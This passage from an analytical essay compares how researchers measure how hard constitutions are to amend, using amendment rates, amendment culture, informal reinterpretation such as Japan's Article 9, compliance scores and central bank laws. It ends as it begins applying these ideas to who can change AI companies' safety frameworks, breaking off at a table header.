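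Tsebelis argues that the actors who had to agree often wanted the same thing. Before 1994 a single party, the PRI, had the qualified majority it needed to change Mexico's constitution at will. Later, several parties signed agreements and acted as one. This explanation is plausible, and it describes absorption on a large scale. But if researchers can appeal to preferences whenever a rigid constitution changes often, the claim that rigidity is sufficient to make amendments rare becomes very hard to refute. A fair test would measure preferences before the amendments, which nobody has managed to do for a large number of countries.

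The score also doesn't reflect who makes the proposal. When a three-year term needs four votes to change, a legislator who controls the agenda and wants five years can get exactly that, while one who wants eight can get almost seven, even though the vetoes are the same in both cases.

### The denominator problem

*Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) lists three recurring problems with this approach: identifying the veto players, determining their preferences, and establishing that they are equivalent. Tsebelis's index treats a two-thirds majority in a body of six as equivalent to one in a body of 600, since each adds 0.67.

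Rosalind Dixon and the economist Richard Holden argue that they are not. In *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (2011), they imagine that each member of a body decides how to vote by tossing a coin. The probability that at least two thirds of $n$ members vote for a change is

$$P(n) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=\lceil 2n/3\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{k},$$

where $\lceil 2n/3\rceil$ is two thirds of $n$ rounded up to a whole number of votes. In a large body the share of heads will nearly always be close to a half, but in a small one a lopsided result is common.

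| Members | Votes needed for two thirds | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 4 | 34% |
| 12 | 8 | 19% |
| 24 | 16 | 8% |
| 100 | 67 | below 1% |

Dixon and Holden call this the denominator problem. They also suggest that large bodies need more time to debate and bargain, although their data give this explanation only limited support.

Their evidence is more than 4,300 yearly observations of the constitutions of 41 American states. States with larger lower houses amended their constitutions less often, after allowing for the required majority, the constitution's length and age, and other factors. They calculate that adding one standard deviation to the size of the house, about 73 members, means 0.27 fewer amendments a year, or 15 percent of the average. This probably understates their result, because coefficients in the type of regression they used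 normally describe proportional changes, which would make the reduction about 23 percent.

They also found that the effect of size nearly disappears in states where a simple majority of the legislature is enough. This fits the coin-toss model, because the chance of getting more than half heads does not shrink as the number of coins grows.

The evidence is far from conclusive. House sizes in the data hardly change over time, so the study mainly compares states with large houses to states with small ones, and these may differ in other ways. In the main regression, states requiring three fifths of the legislature had fewer amendments than states requiring two thirds, which suggests that they do. When Dixon and Holden used each state's overall amendment rate instead of yearly data, the effect of house size was not statistically significant.

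Treating votes as coin tosses also overstates how independently politicians vote. If two disciplined parties hold all 400 seats in a chamber, the outcome depends on two decisions, and adding a hundred members would change little.

In an earlier paper, *Amending the Constitution* (2009), Dixon and Holden estimated how much harder the growth of the voting bodies has made it to amend the United States Constitution. They assumed that the original thresholds struck the right balance in 1789 between protecting minorities and letting them obstruct change. Keeping that balance today would require lowering the two-thirds thresholds in Congress to 53 percent in the House and 59 percent in the Senate, alongside Dixon's 62 percent for the states. They suggest that the Equal Rights Amendment and a ban on flag burning might have passed with lower thresholds. The assumption about 1789 heavily affects the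 exact percentages, but not the direction of the effect.

### Very small bodies

Size matters most when a body has only a few members, as a company board often does. By Tsebelis's method, three directors who must be unanimous would score 1.0, and a 24-member body that needs two thirds would score 0.67. In the coin-toss model, however, the directors approve a change 12.5 percent of the time and the larger body 8 percent. Small boards also can't always match the required fraction exactly. A two-thirds rule requires four votes on a five-member board, which is four fifths. With a sixth director the rule still requires four votes, and the probability of approval rises from 19 to 34 percent.

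A single appointment can also move the core. Suppose the five legislators are a board that needs four votes to change its rules. If a newcomer who wants eight years replaces the member who wants five, the core moves from between five and seven years to between six and eight, and the board could now change a five-year term. In a parliament of several hundred, replacing one member would rarely move the core noticeably.

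Directors are unlikely to vote independently either, since the same people may have appointed them and the same executives brief them. If a board always shares the chief executive's view, the chief executive's position absorbs the board's veto, and counting the board separately overstates how hard change is. Tsebelis's rules avoid this question only because they count popularly elected bodies, and a company has none. To adapt the rules to a board, a researcher would need to know the number of directors, who can appoint or remove them, and what majority they need.

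## Amendment rates and whether procedures explain them

If strict procedures make constitutions hard to change, countries with strict procedures should amend less often. Political scientists have been testing this since the 1990s, with conflicting results. They disagree about statistical methods, but part of the problem is that the amendment rate itself is harder to interpret than it seems.

### Computing the rate

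The rate of 0.11 given earlier for the United States counts all 27 amendments. The main international studies instead count the years in which a country passed at least one. The United States has 16 such years, which lowers its rate to about 0.07, because the states ratified all ten amendments of the Bill of Rights in 1791 and two amendments each in 1913 and 1933. Tsebelis, who uses this method in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, considers it reasonable because countries usually pass all of a year's amendments by the same procedure. But the rate cannot exceed 1, so a country that passes one amendment every year gets the same score as a country that passes ten a year.

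The rate also depends on which years are in the denominator, and Tsebelis counts only those in which the country was a democracy. Young constitutions have erratic rates whichever years one counts. A constitution amended in two of its first four years has a rate of 0.5, which would fall to 0.08 after twenty more years without an amendment.

A plain count also gives a technical correction the same weight as the abolition of slavery. Tsebelis therefore asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into three grades. Fundamental amendments transform an area of the constitution, significant ones alter an important feature without transforming it, and the rest are insignificant. The US amendment that ended slavery is fundamental by these criteria, while the one that gave women the vote is only significant. Up to six experts answered for a country, and Tsebelis took the median grade. His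 team graded the amendments of countries for which no expert answered.

Across Tsebelis's 103 democracies, the average amendment rate is 0.25, or an amendment in one year out of four. The rate falls to 0.12 when only significant and fundamental amendments are counted, and to 0.04, or about one year in 23, for fundamental ones alone. So more than half of the ordinary amendment rate comes from amendments that the experts judged insignificant, and these could easily hide the effect of a strict procedure. Howell and colleagues (2000), whom Tsebelis cites, found that divided government in the United States reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent but increased the number of trivial ones.

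Long constitutions tend to be amended more often because they contain more provisions that may need fixing, and often include policy details that other countries leave to ordinary law. Blake, Cozza and colleagues (2023) accounted for length in their study of 57 democracies, *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*. In a typical version of their model, a constitution with twice as many words has an amendment rate about 50 percent higher, though the margin of error is wide. By that estimate, a constitution ten times as long would have only about four times as many amendment years. Dividing the rate by the number of words to correct for length would therefore make long constitutions look more stable than they are.

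### What a low rate can mean

In simplified form, the amendment rate is

$$a = d \times p,$$

where $d$ is the number of serious attempts per year and $p$ is the proportion that succeed. If politicians in one country try to amend the constitution every year and succeed one time in ten, the rate is 0.1. If politicians in another country try once a decade and always succeed, the rate is also 0.1, though their constitution is much easier to change. Counting the attempts would help, but it would not fully separate the two cases, because politicians seldom start a campaign they expect to lose. A low $p$ therefore tends to lower $d$ as well.

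Attempts to amend a constitution can also be rare where no special procedure deters them. The United Kingdom has no such procedure, but Contiades and Fotiadou describe a kind of rigidity there that comes from a custom of self-restraint in constitutional matters.

People who want change may also get it without amending the constitution. Blake, Cozza and Armstrong recount in *The Social Foundations of Constitutional Innovation* (2026) that members of Franklin Roosevelt's administration feared the Supreme Court would strike down Social Security, and urged him to amend the Constitution. Roosevelt had seen business interests defeat a child labour amendment in New York, and he relied on an ordinary law instead. The Court upheld the law in 1937. The federal government had taken on a large new responsibility without any change in the amendment rate.

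An amendment's chance of success can change while the procedure stays the same. In *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, another chapter of his book, Tsebelis describes two attempts to put a right to own guns into the Czech constitution. The first failed. By the time of the second, in 2021, the Social Democrats had fallen from 25 of the 81 Senate seats to three, and the amendment won the necessary supermajority in both houses. Mussel argues more generally in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate* that the number of veto players depends on the party system as well as the decision rule, which helps to explain why some countries with strict formal requirements amend their constitutions regularly.

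### Amendment culture

Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* is the best-known challenge to the procedural explanation. They examined 790 past and present constitutions from dictatorships and democracies. They used features of the amendment procedure, such as the majority required and the number of bodies that must approve, to try to predict how often each country amended its constitution. Their regressions also controlled for other influences, including the constitution's length and age.

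None of the procedural features had a statistically significant effect, and only the number of approving bodies had the expected sign. Several had the opposite sign, including larger required majorities and a requirement to vote in more than one parliamentary session, which were both associated with more amendments.

Ginsburg and Melton proposed a different explanation, amendment culture, which they define as "the set of shared attitudes about the desirability of amendment". They take these attitudes to be independent of any particular issue and of the pressure for change at the time. No suitable surveys existed, so they used the amendment rate of a country's previous constitution as a proxy, with zero for countries still on their first. This lagged rate predicted amendments better than the procedure did.

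The zero for first constitutions is hard to defend, since it gives a newly independent country the same score as one whose people refused for a century to amend their old constitution. The United States also gets an odd score of zero, because its previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation, lasted less than a decade and was never amended. Albert remarks in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that by this measure American amendment culture is "fossilized". But amending the Articles required the consent of every state legislature, so the zero may well reflect the procedure rather than the culture.

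Tsebelis makes a broader version of this objection. In most of the countries he checked, the amendment procedure was about as rigid under the new constitution as under the old one. If procedures matter, they will have influenced both rates, and the lagged rate will contain some of their effect. Suppose a country's rates under its old and new constitutions are

$$a_1 = c - \beta R + u + e_1 \quad\text{and}\quad a_2 = c - \beta R + u + e_2.$$

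Here $R$ is the rigidity of the procedure, which is the same both times, and $\beta$ is its true effect. The term $u$ stands for lasting traits of the country that the researcher has not measured, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are temporary accidents. If these are all unrelated to $R$ and to one another, a regression that predicts the new rate from the old rate and rigidity will give, on average,

$$a_2 = (1-\lambda)c + \lambda a_1 - (1-\lambda)\beta R,$$

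where $\lambda$ is the share of the variation not due to rigidity that comes from lasting traits. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, rigidity will seem to have only a quarter of its real effect, and the old rate will absorb the rest. The lasting traits could include attitudes to amendment, so the result is compatible with Ginsburg and Melton's theory. But they could just as well include a stable party system, and the lagged rate cannot tell a researcher which it is.

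Tsebelis supports the objection with artificial data, in which he set the true effects of three procedural features at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 and the true effect of the lagged rate at 0.8. With 100 imaginary countries, the regression estimated the procedural effects at −0.58, 0.10 and −0.01, and the effect of the lagged rate at 0.98. These results look a lot like Ginsburg and Melton's. However, the procedural estimates were so imprecise that the true values all fall within the margin of error. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the method exaggerates the effect of the lagged rate, but only weak evidence that it underestimates the effects of procedures.

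Contiades and Fotiadou doubt that anyone can measure amendment culture. They ask whether the attitudes of citizens, politicians or judges count, and whether amendments made under a dictatorship reveal anything about attitudes in the democracy that follows. They also think Ginsburg and Melton misread how procedures work in practice. In Greece, a general election must take place between parliament's two decisions on an amendment, and Ginsburg and Melton suggest that public opinion might shift in the meantime. Contiades and Fotiadou argue that Greeks hardly think about amendments when they vote in general elections, and that the real obstacle is distrust between parties that need each other's votes. The same objection applies to the procedural indices, several of which award points for an intervening election in any country.

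### Rigidity and the spread of rates

Tsebelis blames the negative findings on badly chosen variables and the wrong kind of regression. An ordinary regression draws a line through the data and assumes that countries are scattered equally widely around it at every level of rigidity. Since he expects flexible constitutions to differ more from one another than rigid ones do, he uses a heteroskedastic regression, one that allows the scatter to vary. It has an equation for the average rate and another for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

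$$\text{average} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 R, \qquad \ln(\text{variance}) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 R.$$

Tsebelis expects both $\alpha_1$ and $\gamma_1$ to be negative, and they are. For all amendments, the average is $0.519 - 0.298R$ and the logarithm of the variance is $-2.022 - 0.910R$. The table below applies his estimates to a flexible constitution with a score of 0.6 and a rigid one with a score of 1.2, roughly one standard deviation below and above the mean.

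| Amendments counted | Average rate, flexible | Average rate, rigid | Standard deviation, flexible | Standard deviation, rigid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Significant and fundamental | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Fundamental only | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

He tests the model by measuring how much the fit improves when rigidity can affect the average, and then how much more it improves when rigidity can also affect the variance. Each test gives a chi-square statistic, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

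| Amendments counted | Improvement from the average | Further improvement from the variance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.60 | 2.63 |
| Significant and fundamental | 7.02 | 12.09 |
| Fundamental only | 4.27 | 76.37 |

Democracies with stricter procedures amend their constitutions less often on average. When Tsebelis counts all amendments, this holds even under a definition of democracy so strict that only 35 countries remain. For fundamental amendments alone, the effect on the average is no longer significant once the sample falls to 83 countries.

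The effect is modest, though. In an ordinary regression, a chi-square of 9.60 with 103 countries means that rigidity accounts for

$$1 - e^{-9.60/103} \approx 0.09,$$

or 9 percent of the variation in amendment rates. The same calculation gives 7 percent for significant and fundamental amendments together, and 4 percent for fundamental ones. The remaining 90 percent or more comes from something else.

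The result about variance needs more caution. It is not significant when all amendments are counted, and even a significant result might not mean much, because a rate cannot fall below zero. When the average is close to zero, rates have to bunch together, whatever made them low. If amendments happened at random, the variance would shrink in proportion to the average. Blake and colleagues used a type of model that builds in this link, with data on all amendments, and found that rigidity still lowered the average but had no clear additional effect on the spread of the rates.

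For fundamental amendments, the floor at zero cannot fully explain the difference in variance. The average for the rigid constitution is 38 percent of the average for the flexible one, but the variance is only about 3 percent as large. Tsebelis's theory predicts this pattern, but a few flexible countries with extreme rates could produce much the same result, because variance is very sensitive to extremes.

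### Measuring culture with surveys

Tarabar and Young tried to measure culture without using amendment rates. They took up to 128 periods, each under a single constitution, from 54 countries and compared the amendment rates with Geert Hofstede's cultural scores. More individualistic countries amended more often, and countries whose people dislike uncertainty amended less. They argue that individualists favour any amendment that serves their own interests, while people who dislike uncertainty prefer to keep the constitution they know. Once they controlled for these traits, the lagged amendment rate was no longer a robust predictor. Their results undermine Ginsburg and Melton's measure but support the idea that culture matters.

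Tsebelis replies that such broad traits should show up first in policies they affect more directly. Individualists ought to resist taxes, but in a sample of 28 democracies he found that more individualistic countries collected more income tax as a share of their economies. Countries that dislike uncertainty ought to have steadier economic growth, but he found no such relationship. The test is not very convincing, because rich countries tend to be both individualistic and good at collecting income tax, and no electorate can simply choose steady growth.

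The data are easier to criticize. Hofstede's scores come from surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, who were not representative of their countries. Tsebelis also cites Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), who found poor internal consistency in a later version of the questionnaire. Each country has one fixed score per trait, so the scores cannot explain why its amendment rate changes over time. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 128 constitutional periods share only 54 sets of cultural scores.

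### Social capital

Blake and colleagues test procedures and social conditions together, focusing on social capital (civic participation and trusting attitudes). Strict procedures make it harder to negotiate an amendment and organise support for it. Blake and colleagues argue that trust and active citizens' groups make both easier, so countries with more social capital should amend their constitutions more often under the same rules.

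Blake and colleagues compare 57 democracies using Tsebelis's rigidity index and answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. A one-standard-deviation rise in rigidity goes with an amendment rate roughly 35 to 40 percent lower. Rates were higher where citizens trusted political institutions more, and where civic activism was more common, meaning that more people had signed petitions, joined boycotts or demonstrated. Group membership had no clear effect, although the abstract lists it among the things that can offset strict rules. Blake and colleagues accept an effect if there is at least a 90 percent probability that it has the stated sign, which is a lenient standard. The result for civic activism would easily pass a stricter standard, but the result for trust would not.

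They use their theory to explain the gap between India and Spain, two countries with flexible constitutions whose amendment rates differ more than tenfold. India ranks 15th of 57 countries for confidence in political parties and in the top ten for group membership, while Spain ranks 46th and 35th. But Spain ranks second, ahead of India, for taking part in demonstrations, which are part of the activism measure that produced their strongest result.

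Tsebelis repeated the comparison for the same 57 countries with his three grades of amendment. When he included all the social measures at once, rigidity was significant for every grade, while civic activism was significant only for all amendments together. He concludes that institutions are a more robust explanation than culture. His figures support this for significant and fundamental amendments, but less clearly for all amendments together. In that category, rigidity narrowly misses significance when he pairs it with political trust or group membership. Rigidity and trust together explain 8 percent of the variation, while rigidity and activism explain 20 percent.

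He attributes the strength of activism to petition signing alone, and asks why petitions should cause amendments. The question is fair, because a researcher who can choose among dozens of social indicators is likely to find one that correlates with almost anything.

Blake and colleagues also followed 80 democracies over time, up to 2013. Countries were more likely to pass an amendment in years when their civil society was more active than usual. Comparing each country with itself is an improvement because it rules out fixed differences between countries. They add that the effect was large in India, which has a reputation for a flexible amendment culture, and small in the United States and Japan, which have reputations for rigid ones. But their model assumes one underlying effect for all countries and converts it into a change in probability. That change is bound to be small in countries that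 hardly ever amend, so the match with their reputations is only weak confirmation.

In 16 of these countries, the measured rigidity also changed over time, and amendments became less likely as it rose. It changed because seats in the legislature became more or less divided among parties, while the procedures stayed the same. As in the Czech case, this is evidence about political division rather than written rules.

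Blake and colleagues studied amendments in the American states from 1987 to 2009, separating their proposal by legislatures from their ratification by voters. Whether a legislature needed two thirds or a simple majority made no clear difference to the number of proposals, but stricter referendum rules reduced the number that voters ratified. Rising social capital led to more proposals, which led to more ratified amendments. In the equation $a = d \times p$, social capital seems to have worked mainly by increasing $d$, the number of attempts, so it would raise a state's amendment rate even if each attempt were as hard as before.

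An additional stage can even improve an amendment's chances. In their later book, Blake and colleagues describe how Ireland repealed its constitutional ban on abortion. Supporters of repeal accepted an extra step, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people, at a time when the public had little trust in politicians. The assembly recommended repeal, and voters approved it by a wide margin. Blake and colleagues argue that voters found the recommendation credible because it came from other citizens. An index that simply adds up the participants would count the assembly as another obstacle.

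### Inferring rigidity from a rate

The evidence that strict procedures reduce amendment in democracies is now fairly good. Tsebelis finds this effect, and so do Blake and colleagues with a different statistical model. The two studies are not fully independent, since they share an index and much of their data. Ginsburg and Melton's negative result does not refute the finding, because their sample includes the dictatorships that Tsebelis leaves out and their use of the lagged amendment rate could have hidden part of the effect.

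If rigidity explains 9 percent of the variation in amendment rates, a researcher cannot reliably infer the rigidity of a country's procedure from its amendment rate. Knowing the rate would reduce the typical error in guessing the rigidity score by less than 5 percent, compared with guessing the average score for every country.

A high amendment rate is more informative than a low one. Frequent major amendments show that the people in charge could make them, even if the written procedure was demanding, as in Mexico. A low rate has several possible causes, and researchers need separate evidence to distinguish them. The most useful evidence would be a determined attempt at change that failed because of the procedure.

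These problems get worse with fewer documents. Tsebelis accepts that unwritten norms may affect a particular country more than its written procedure does, but he argues that these influences cancel out over a large sample. In another simulation, he gave written rigidity a true effect of −0.6 on the frequency of amendment and added a lot of random noise to represent everything else. His estimate of the effect was −0.62 with 100 simulated countries and −1.55 with ten. By the standard formula, a sample of twelve with the same amount of noise would have a typical error of about 0.75, which is larger than the effect itself.

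A study of AI safety frameworks would have a sample of about this size. Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture would not help, because a company's first safety framework has no predecessor, so every company would start with a score of zero.

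## Change that leaves the text alone

Neither procedural scores nor amendment rates pick up informal change, which can come from judges, governments or legislators.

### Reinterpretation, disuse and workarounds

The best-known informal changes come from courts, as when the US Supreme Court withdrew the right to abortion in 2022. Such a change can be hard to achieve. Opponents of *Roe v. Wade* needed almost fifty years and several new appointments to the Court to get it overturned.

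A clause can also fall out of use. Canada's constitution lets the federal government cancel a provincial law within a year of receiving it. No government has done so since 1943, and constitutional lawyers generally think the power can no longer be used. Someone who coded only the text would still record a federal veto over provincial laws.

Politicians can also work around a clause by passing an ordinary law. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but presidents often ask both houses of Congress to pass a statute instead. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way by 61 votes to 38. It would have failed as a treaty, because it would have needed 66 votes.

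### Japan's Article 9

Article 9 of Japan's constitution, in force since 1947, renounces war and prohibits "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". Japan has nevertheless had armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, since 1954. Successive governments argued that the minimum force needed for self-defence is not "war potential". Until 2014, they also held that Japan could not use force to defend an ally.

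Prime Minister Shinzo Abe wanted to amend Japan's constitution, and in 2013 he proposed starting with the amendment procedure, lowering the vote required in each house from two thirds to a simple majority. The proposal was unpopular, and he dropped it. In July 2014 his cabinet instead announced a new interpretation of Article 9 that allowed Japan to fight for a close partner if an attack on that partner threatened Japan's own survival. Parliament passed laws to put this interpretation into effect in 2015, by ordinary majorities.

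An amendment index would not have registered the 2014 change. Under La Porta's rule, Japan scored 4 both before and after it, with one point each for the legislature, the supermajority, the second house and the referendum. The amendment rate was also unchanged, at zero amendments in 79 years. Both figures would be the same if Japan had never rearmed. Under the same rule, the route Abe took scores only 2, for majorities in both houses. That route had limits, because the cabinet still accepted that Article 9 allows Japan only the minimum necessary force. A larger change might have required an amendment.

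Reinterpretation may also have helped to keep Japan's amendment rate at zero. Sakaiya (2026) notes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that Japanese voters broadly support the military buildup but disagree with the ruling party about the need to amend Article 9. One plausible reason is that the buildup has gone ahead without an amendment. An easy informal route lowers $d$, the number of serious attempts, in the equation $a = d \times p$.

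The ruling party now wants Article 9 to mention the Self-Defense Forces explicitly, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). If it succeeds, Japan's amendment rate will rise above zero for the first time, because of a change that may do little more than confirm an existing practice. The rate will still exclude the 2014 decision, which changed the circumstances in which Japan may go to war.

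### Albert's case against rankings

In *Measuring Amendment Difficulty*, a chapter of his 2019 book on constitutional amendments, the legal scholar Richard Albert argues that no ranking of codified amendment rules is reliable, because they all leave out sources of difficulty that are not in the text. He names four: uncodified changes to the amendment rules themselves, public veneration of the constitution, variation in difficulty over time, and amendment culture.

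Ginsburg and Melton treat culture as a single scale from reluctance to willingness, but Albert describes three cultures with different effects. An accelerating culture makes amendment easier than the rules alone would make it. A redirecting culture leads people who want change to use other routes, and an incapacitating culture stops amendment almost entirely. Mexico's record seems to fit an accelerating culture, and Japan's a redirecting one.

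Canada may fit the third. Albert's *The Difficulty of Constitutional Amendment in Canada* suggests that its constitution may be even harder to amend than that of the United States. Under the general procedure, an amendment needs the approval of Parliament and of seven of the ten provinces, together having at least half the population. No single province has a veto. But a federal law of 1996 prohibits ministers from proposing many such amendments without the consent of Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, two Atlantic provinces and two Prairie provinces. Each pair must have at least half of its region's population, and Alberta alone has more than half of the Prairie population. Seven provinces can still be enough, but Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta now each have a veto over these amendments. Supreme Court decisions impose further requirements.

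Albert concludes that the rankings are "doomed to failure" and may not be worth the effort. His evidence is a good reason not to measure from the constitution alone, but it doesn't rule out measurement. The law of 1996 and the Supreme Court's decisions are outside the constitution, but anyone can read them, so a coder could score them too. Researchers can account for variation over time by scoring each period separately, and they can study veneration with surveys. Culture is the hardest to measure, because inferring it from a lack of amendments would be circular. Albert himself compares amendment difficulty in his claim about Canada, using evidence from inside and outside the text.

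In *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, another chapter of *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis explains why he treats unwritten factors as random error that cancels out over a large sample. These factors make amendment easier in some countries and harder in others, and nobody has a rule for predicting which. He also doubts that different researchers would identify the same norms. In a simulation, he gave written rigidity a standard deviation of 2 and the unwritten part a standard deviation of 5, to reflect Albert's view that unwritten rules may matter more. Written and actual rigidity differed by 1.46 points for a single imaginary country, but their averages across 100 countries differed by only 0.03.

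Averages do not rescue a ranking, though. With Tsebelis's numbers, the correlation between written and actual rigidity is

$$\rho = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+5^2}} \approx 0.37.$$

If someone picks two countries at random, the probability that the one with the stricter text is really the harder one to amend is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 0.62,$$

which is not much better than tossing a coin. The simulation supports Tsebelis on average effects and Albert on rankings.

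The errors also cancel out only if unwritten factors are unrelated to written ones, and Japan's case suggests they may be related. If strict procedures push politicians towards reinterpretation, the countries with the most rigid texts will tend to have the most informal change. Suppose informal change offsets half of each extra point of written rigidity. A text-based index would then exaggerate the differences between countries by a factor of two, and adding more countries would not correct this.

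Tsebelis suggests a way to bring Albert's factors into the analysis. Researchers could compare particular articles before and after an unwritten change and record whether the change made them more or less restrictive. They would have to establish what each article meant in practice at both dates.

### Promised and respected rights

The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg made an influential attempt to score practice against text in their article "Sham Constitutions" (2013). Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023) describe the method in *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*. Law and Versteeg read 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010, and looked for 15 rights, including fair trials, freedom of religion and education. Let $p_j$ be 1 if a constitution promises right $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $r_j$ run from 0 to 1 according to how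 well the government respects that right. The country's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{15} p_j r_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{15} p_j},$$

the share of its promises that it keeps. If a constitution promises ten rights, and the government fully respects six of them and half respects two, the score is $(6 + 1)/10 = 0.7$.

Rights that the constitution does not promise do not affect the score. Countries that promise little therefore do not score too badly, however they behave, as Law explained in a blog post, *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012). Sudan had the worst score, followed closely by Zimbabwe, while Uganda was outside the worst 25 despite its poor record. Albert (2013) reports in *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* that China was among the 25 worst shams in 1986 but not in 2006. By then it was on a list of the 25 constitutions that neither promised nor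 delivered much.

Gutmann and colleagues built a successor that covers 14 rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. They give 1 for a promise kept, 0 for a promise broken and 0.5 where the constitution makes no promise. The database uses factor analysis to set some of the weights, but if all the rules had equal weight, a country that made one promise and kept it would score $(1 + 13 \times 0.5)/14 = 0.54$, and a country that made five and kept them all would score 0.68. Law and Versteeg's formula gives both countries a perfect 1. The two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.92, so the choice matters mainly for countries that promise very little.

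Gutmann and colleagues found that compliance rose sharply around 1990 and correlates strongly with democracy, at 0.72. Part of that correlation is automatic, since the 14 rules include freedom of assembly and the right to form parties. Compliance was also higher under constitutions that allow the dismissal of a head of state or government for violating them, but requiring leaders to swear an oath to the constitution made no clear difference.

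The number of promises had no significant correlation with compliance. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) found that new constitutions with many rights did worse at protecting rights in practice than those with fewer. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes, and neither is a reason to treat a long list of promises as a sign of restraint.

All these scores depend on who judges how well a government respects a right. Law and Versteeg had to combine five sources on practice and choose the literacy rate at which a country fulfils a right to education. Gutmann and colleagues rely on V-Dem, which asks experts to rate specific institutions, usually on a five-point scale. Gutmann and colleagues treat the top two grades as compliance, so a government that arbitrarily bans peaceful assemblies in rare cases still counts as compliant.

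V-Dem also asks its experts directly how far the government respects the constitution. Gutmann and colleagues trust those answers less, because nobody knows how each expert defines compliance. Some experts rated compliance in Algeria before 1962, when it was not yet independent and had no constitution. The ratings also put present-day China above the United States.

Article 9 would be difficult to score even with perfect information about Japan's armed forces. A coder who takes the words literally would give Japan a 0 for every year since 1954, while one who accepts the government's interpretation would give it a 1. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional, and many Japanese constitutional scholars consider the 2015 laws a breach. The formula can measure compliance only after somebody has decided what the rule requires, so it cannot distinguish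 a breach from an informal change.

### Central bank laws and governor turnover

Economists had a similar problem in measuring how independent central banks are. Governments are often tempted to have the central bank finance their spending, which can cause inflation, so economists expected countries with more independent banks to have less of it. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the laws of up to 72 countries on 16 items, each from 0 to 1. They combined the items into a legal index,

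$$L = 0.20G + 0.15P + 0.15O + 0.50B,$$

where $G$ covers the governor's appointment, term and dismissal, $P$ the bank's power over policy, $O$ the priority of stable prices among its objectives, and $B$ the limits on its lending to the government.

Their main measure of practice was much simpler:

$$T = \frac{\text{changes of governor}}{\text{years}}.$$

A government that keeps replacing governors can pick people who will do what it wants. From 1950 to 1989, the average number of governor changes per year ranged from 0.03 in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where governors lasted about 13 months on average. Argentine law set a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Argentina's legal index in the 1980s was 0.40, above the median.

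The rank correlation between legal scores and turnover was almost exactly zero. If practice had followed the law, countries with high legal scores would have had low turnover. Cukierman and colleagues then used both measures to explain inflation. They converted the inflation rate $\pi$ into $D = \pi/(1+\pi)$, so that a few countries with extreme inflation would not dominate the results. The table shows how much $D$ changes when each measure rises by 1.

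| Measure | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal index | −0.06 (significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Governor turnover | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.28 (significant) |

In industrial countries, stronger laws were associated with lower inflation. In developing countries, the law made no detectable difference to inflation, but turnover of governors did. Replacing the governor every two years instead of every four raises $T$ by 0.25 and $D$ by 0.07, equivalent to inflation rising from 10 percent to about 19 percent.

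Cukierman and colleagues also divided governors' actual average term by their legal term. This ratio (about 0.27 for Argentina) is the closest equivalent to Law and Versteeg's share of promises kept. It predicted inflation when they used it instead of turnover, but was no longer significant when they included both. Inflation seems to have depended on how long governors actually stayed, and their legal term added nothing to the prediction.

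Low turnover is as ambiguous as a low amendment rate, because a governor who always obeys the government may also keep the job for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspect this happened in some countries with exceptionally low turnover, such as Iceland and the United Kingdom. High turnover can result from inflation as well as cause it. In their data, turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and inflation also predicted later turnover.

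*Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) retested the link between turnover and inflation with data from the 1990s. It found that turnover was often not significant after controlling for other influences, and that where it was significant, the result depended on including countries with high inflation. This weakens the claim that turnover explains inflation in general, but it does not affect the finding that the legal scores and the turnover rates were almost unrelated.

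### Text, practice and an outside judge

These methods work only if the text is clear enough for a reader to tell what would violate it. A four-year term is clear enough, but people have argued for seventy years about what a ban on "war potential" forbids. Researchers also have to be able to observe the practice. The date a governor leaves office is public, but governments hide torture, so measures of it depend on how much monitors can discover.

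The judge should also be someone other than the rule's author or the body bound by it. Abe's cabinet would have reported full compliance with Article 9 both before and after it changed the interpretation. Cukierman and colleagues supplemented their data with a questionnaire about actual practice in 23 countries, but they sent it to specialists at central banks, who may have been assessing their own employers. Measuring turnover avoids this problem because counting governors takes almost no judgment. An AI developer that interprets its own safety framework is in much the same position as Abe's cabinet, and outsiders may not be able to see the test results behind its decisions.

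## Who can change an AI safety framework, and how

Amendment clauses in AI safety frameworks are short, often a few sentences near the end of the document, and omit details that almost any constitution would include. The table below covers three of them. The Anthropic column describes version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 8, 2026. OpenAI has two documents, the Frontier Governance Framework and the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August 2026.

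| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
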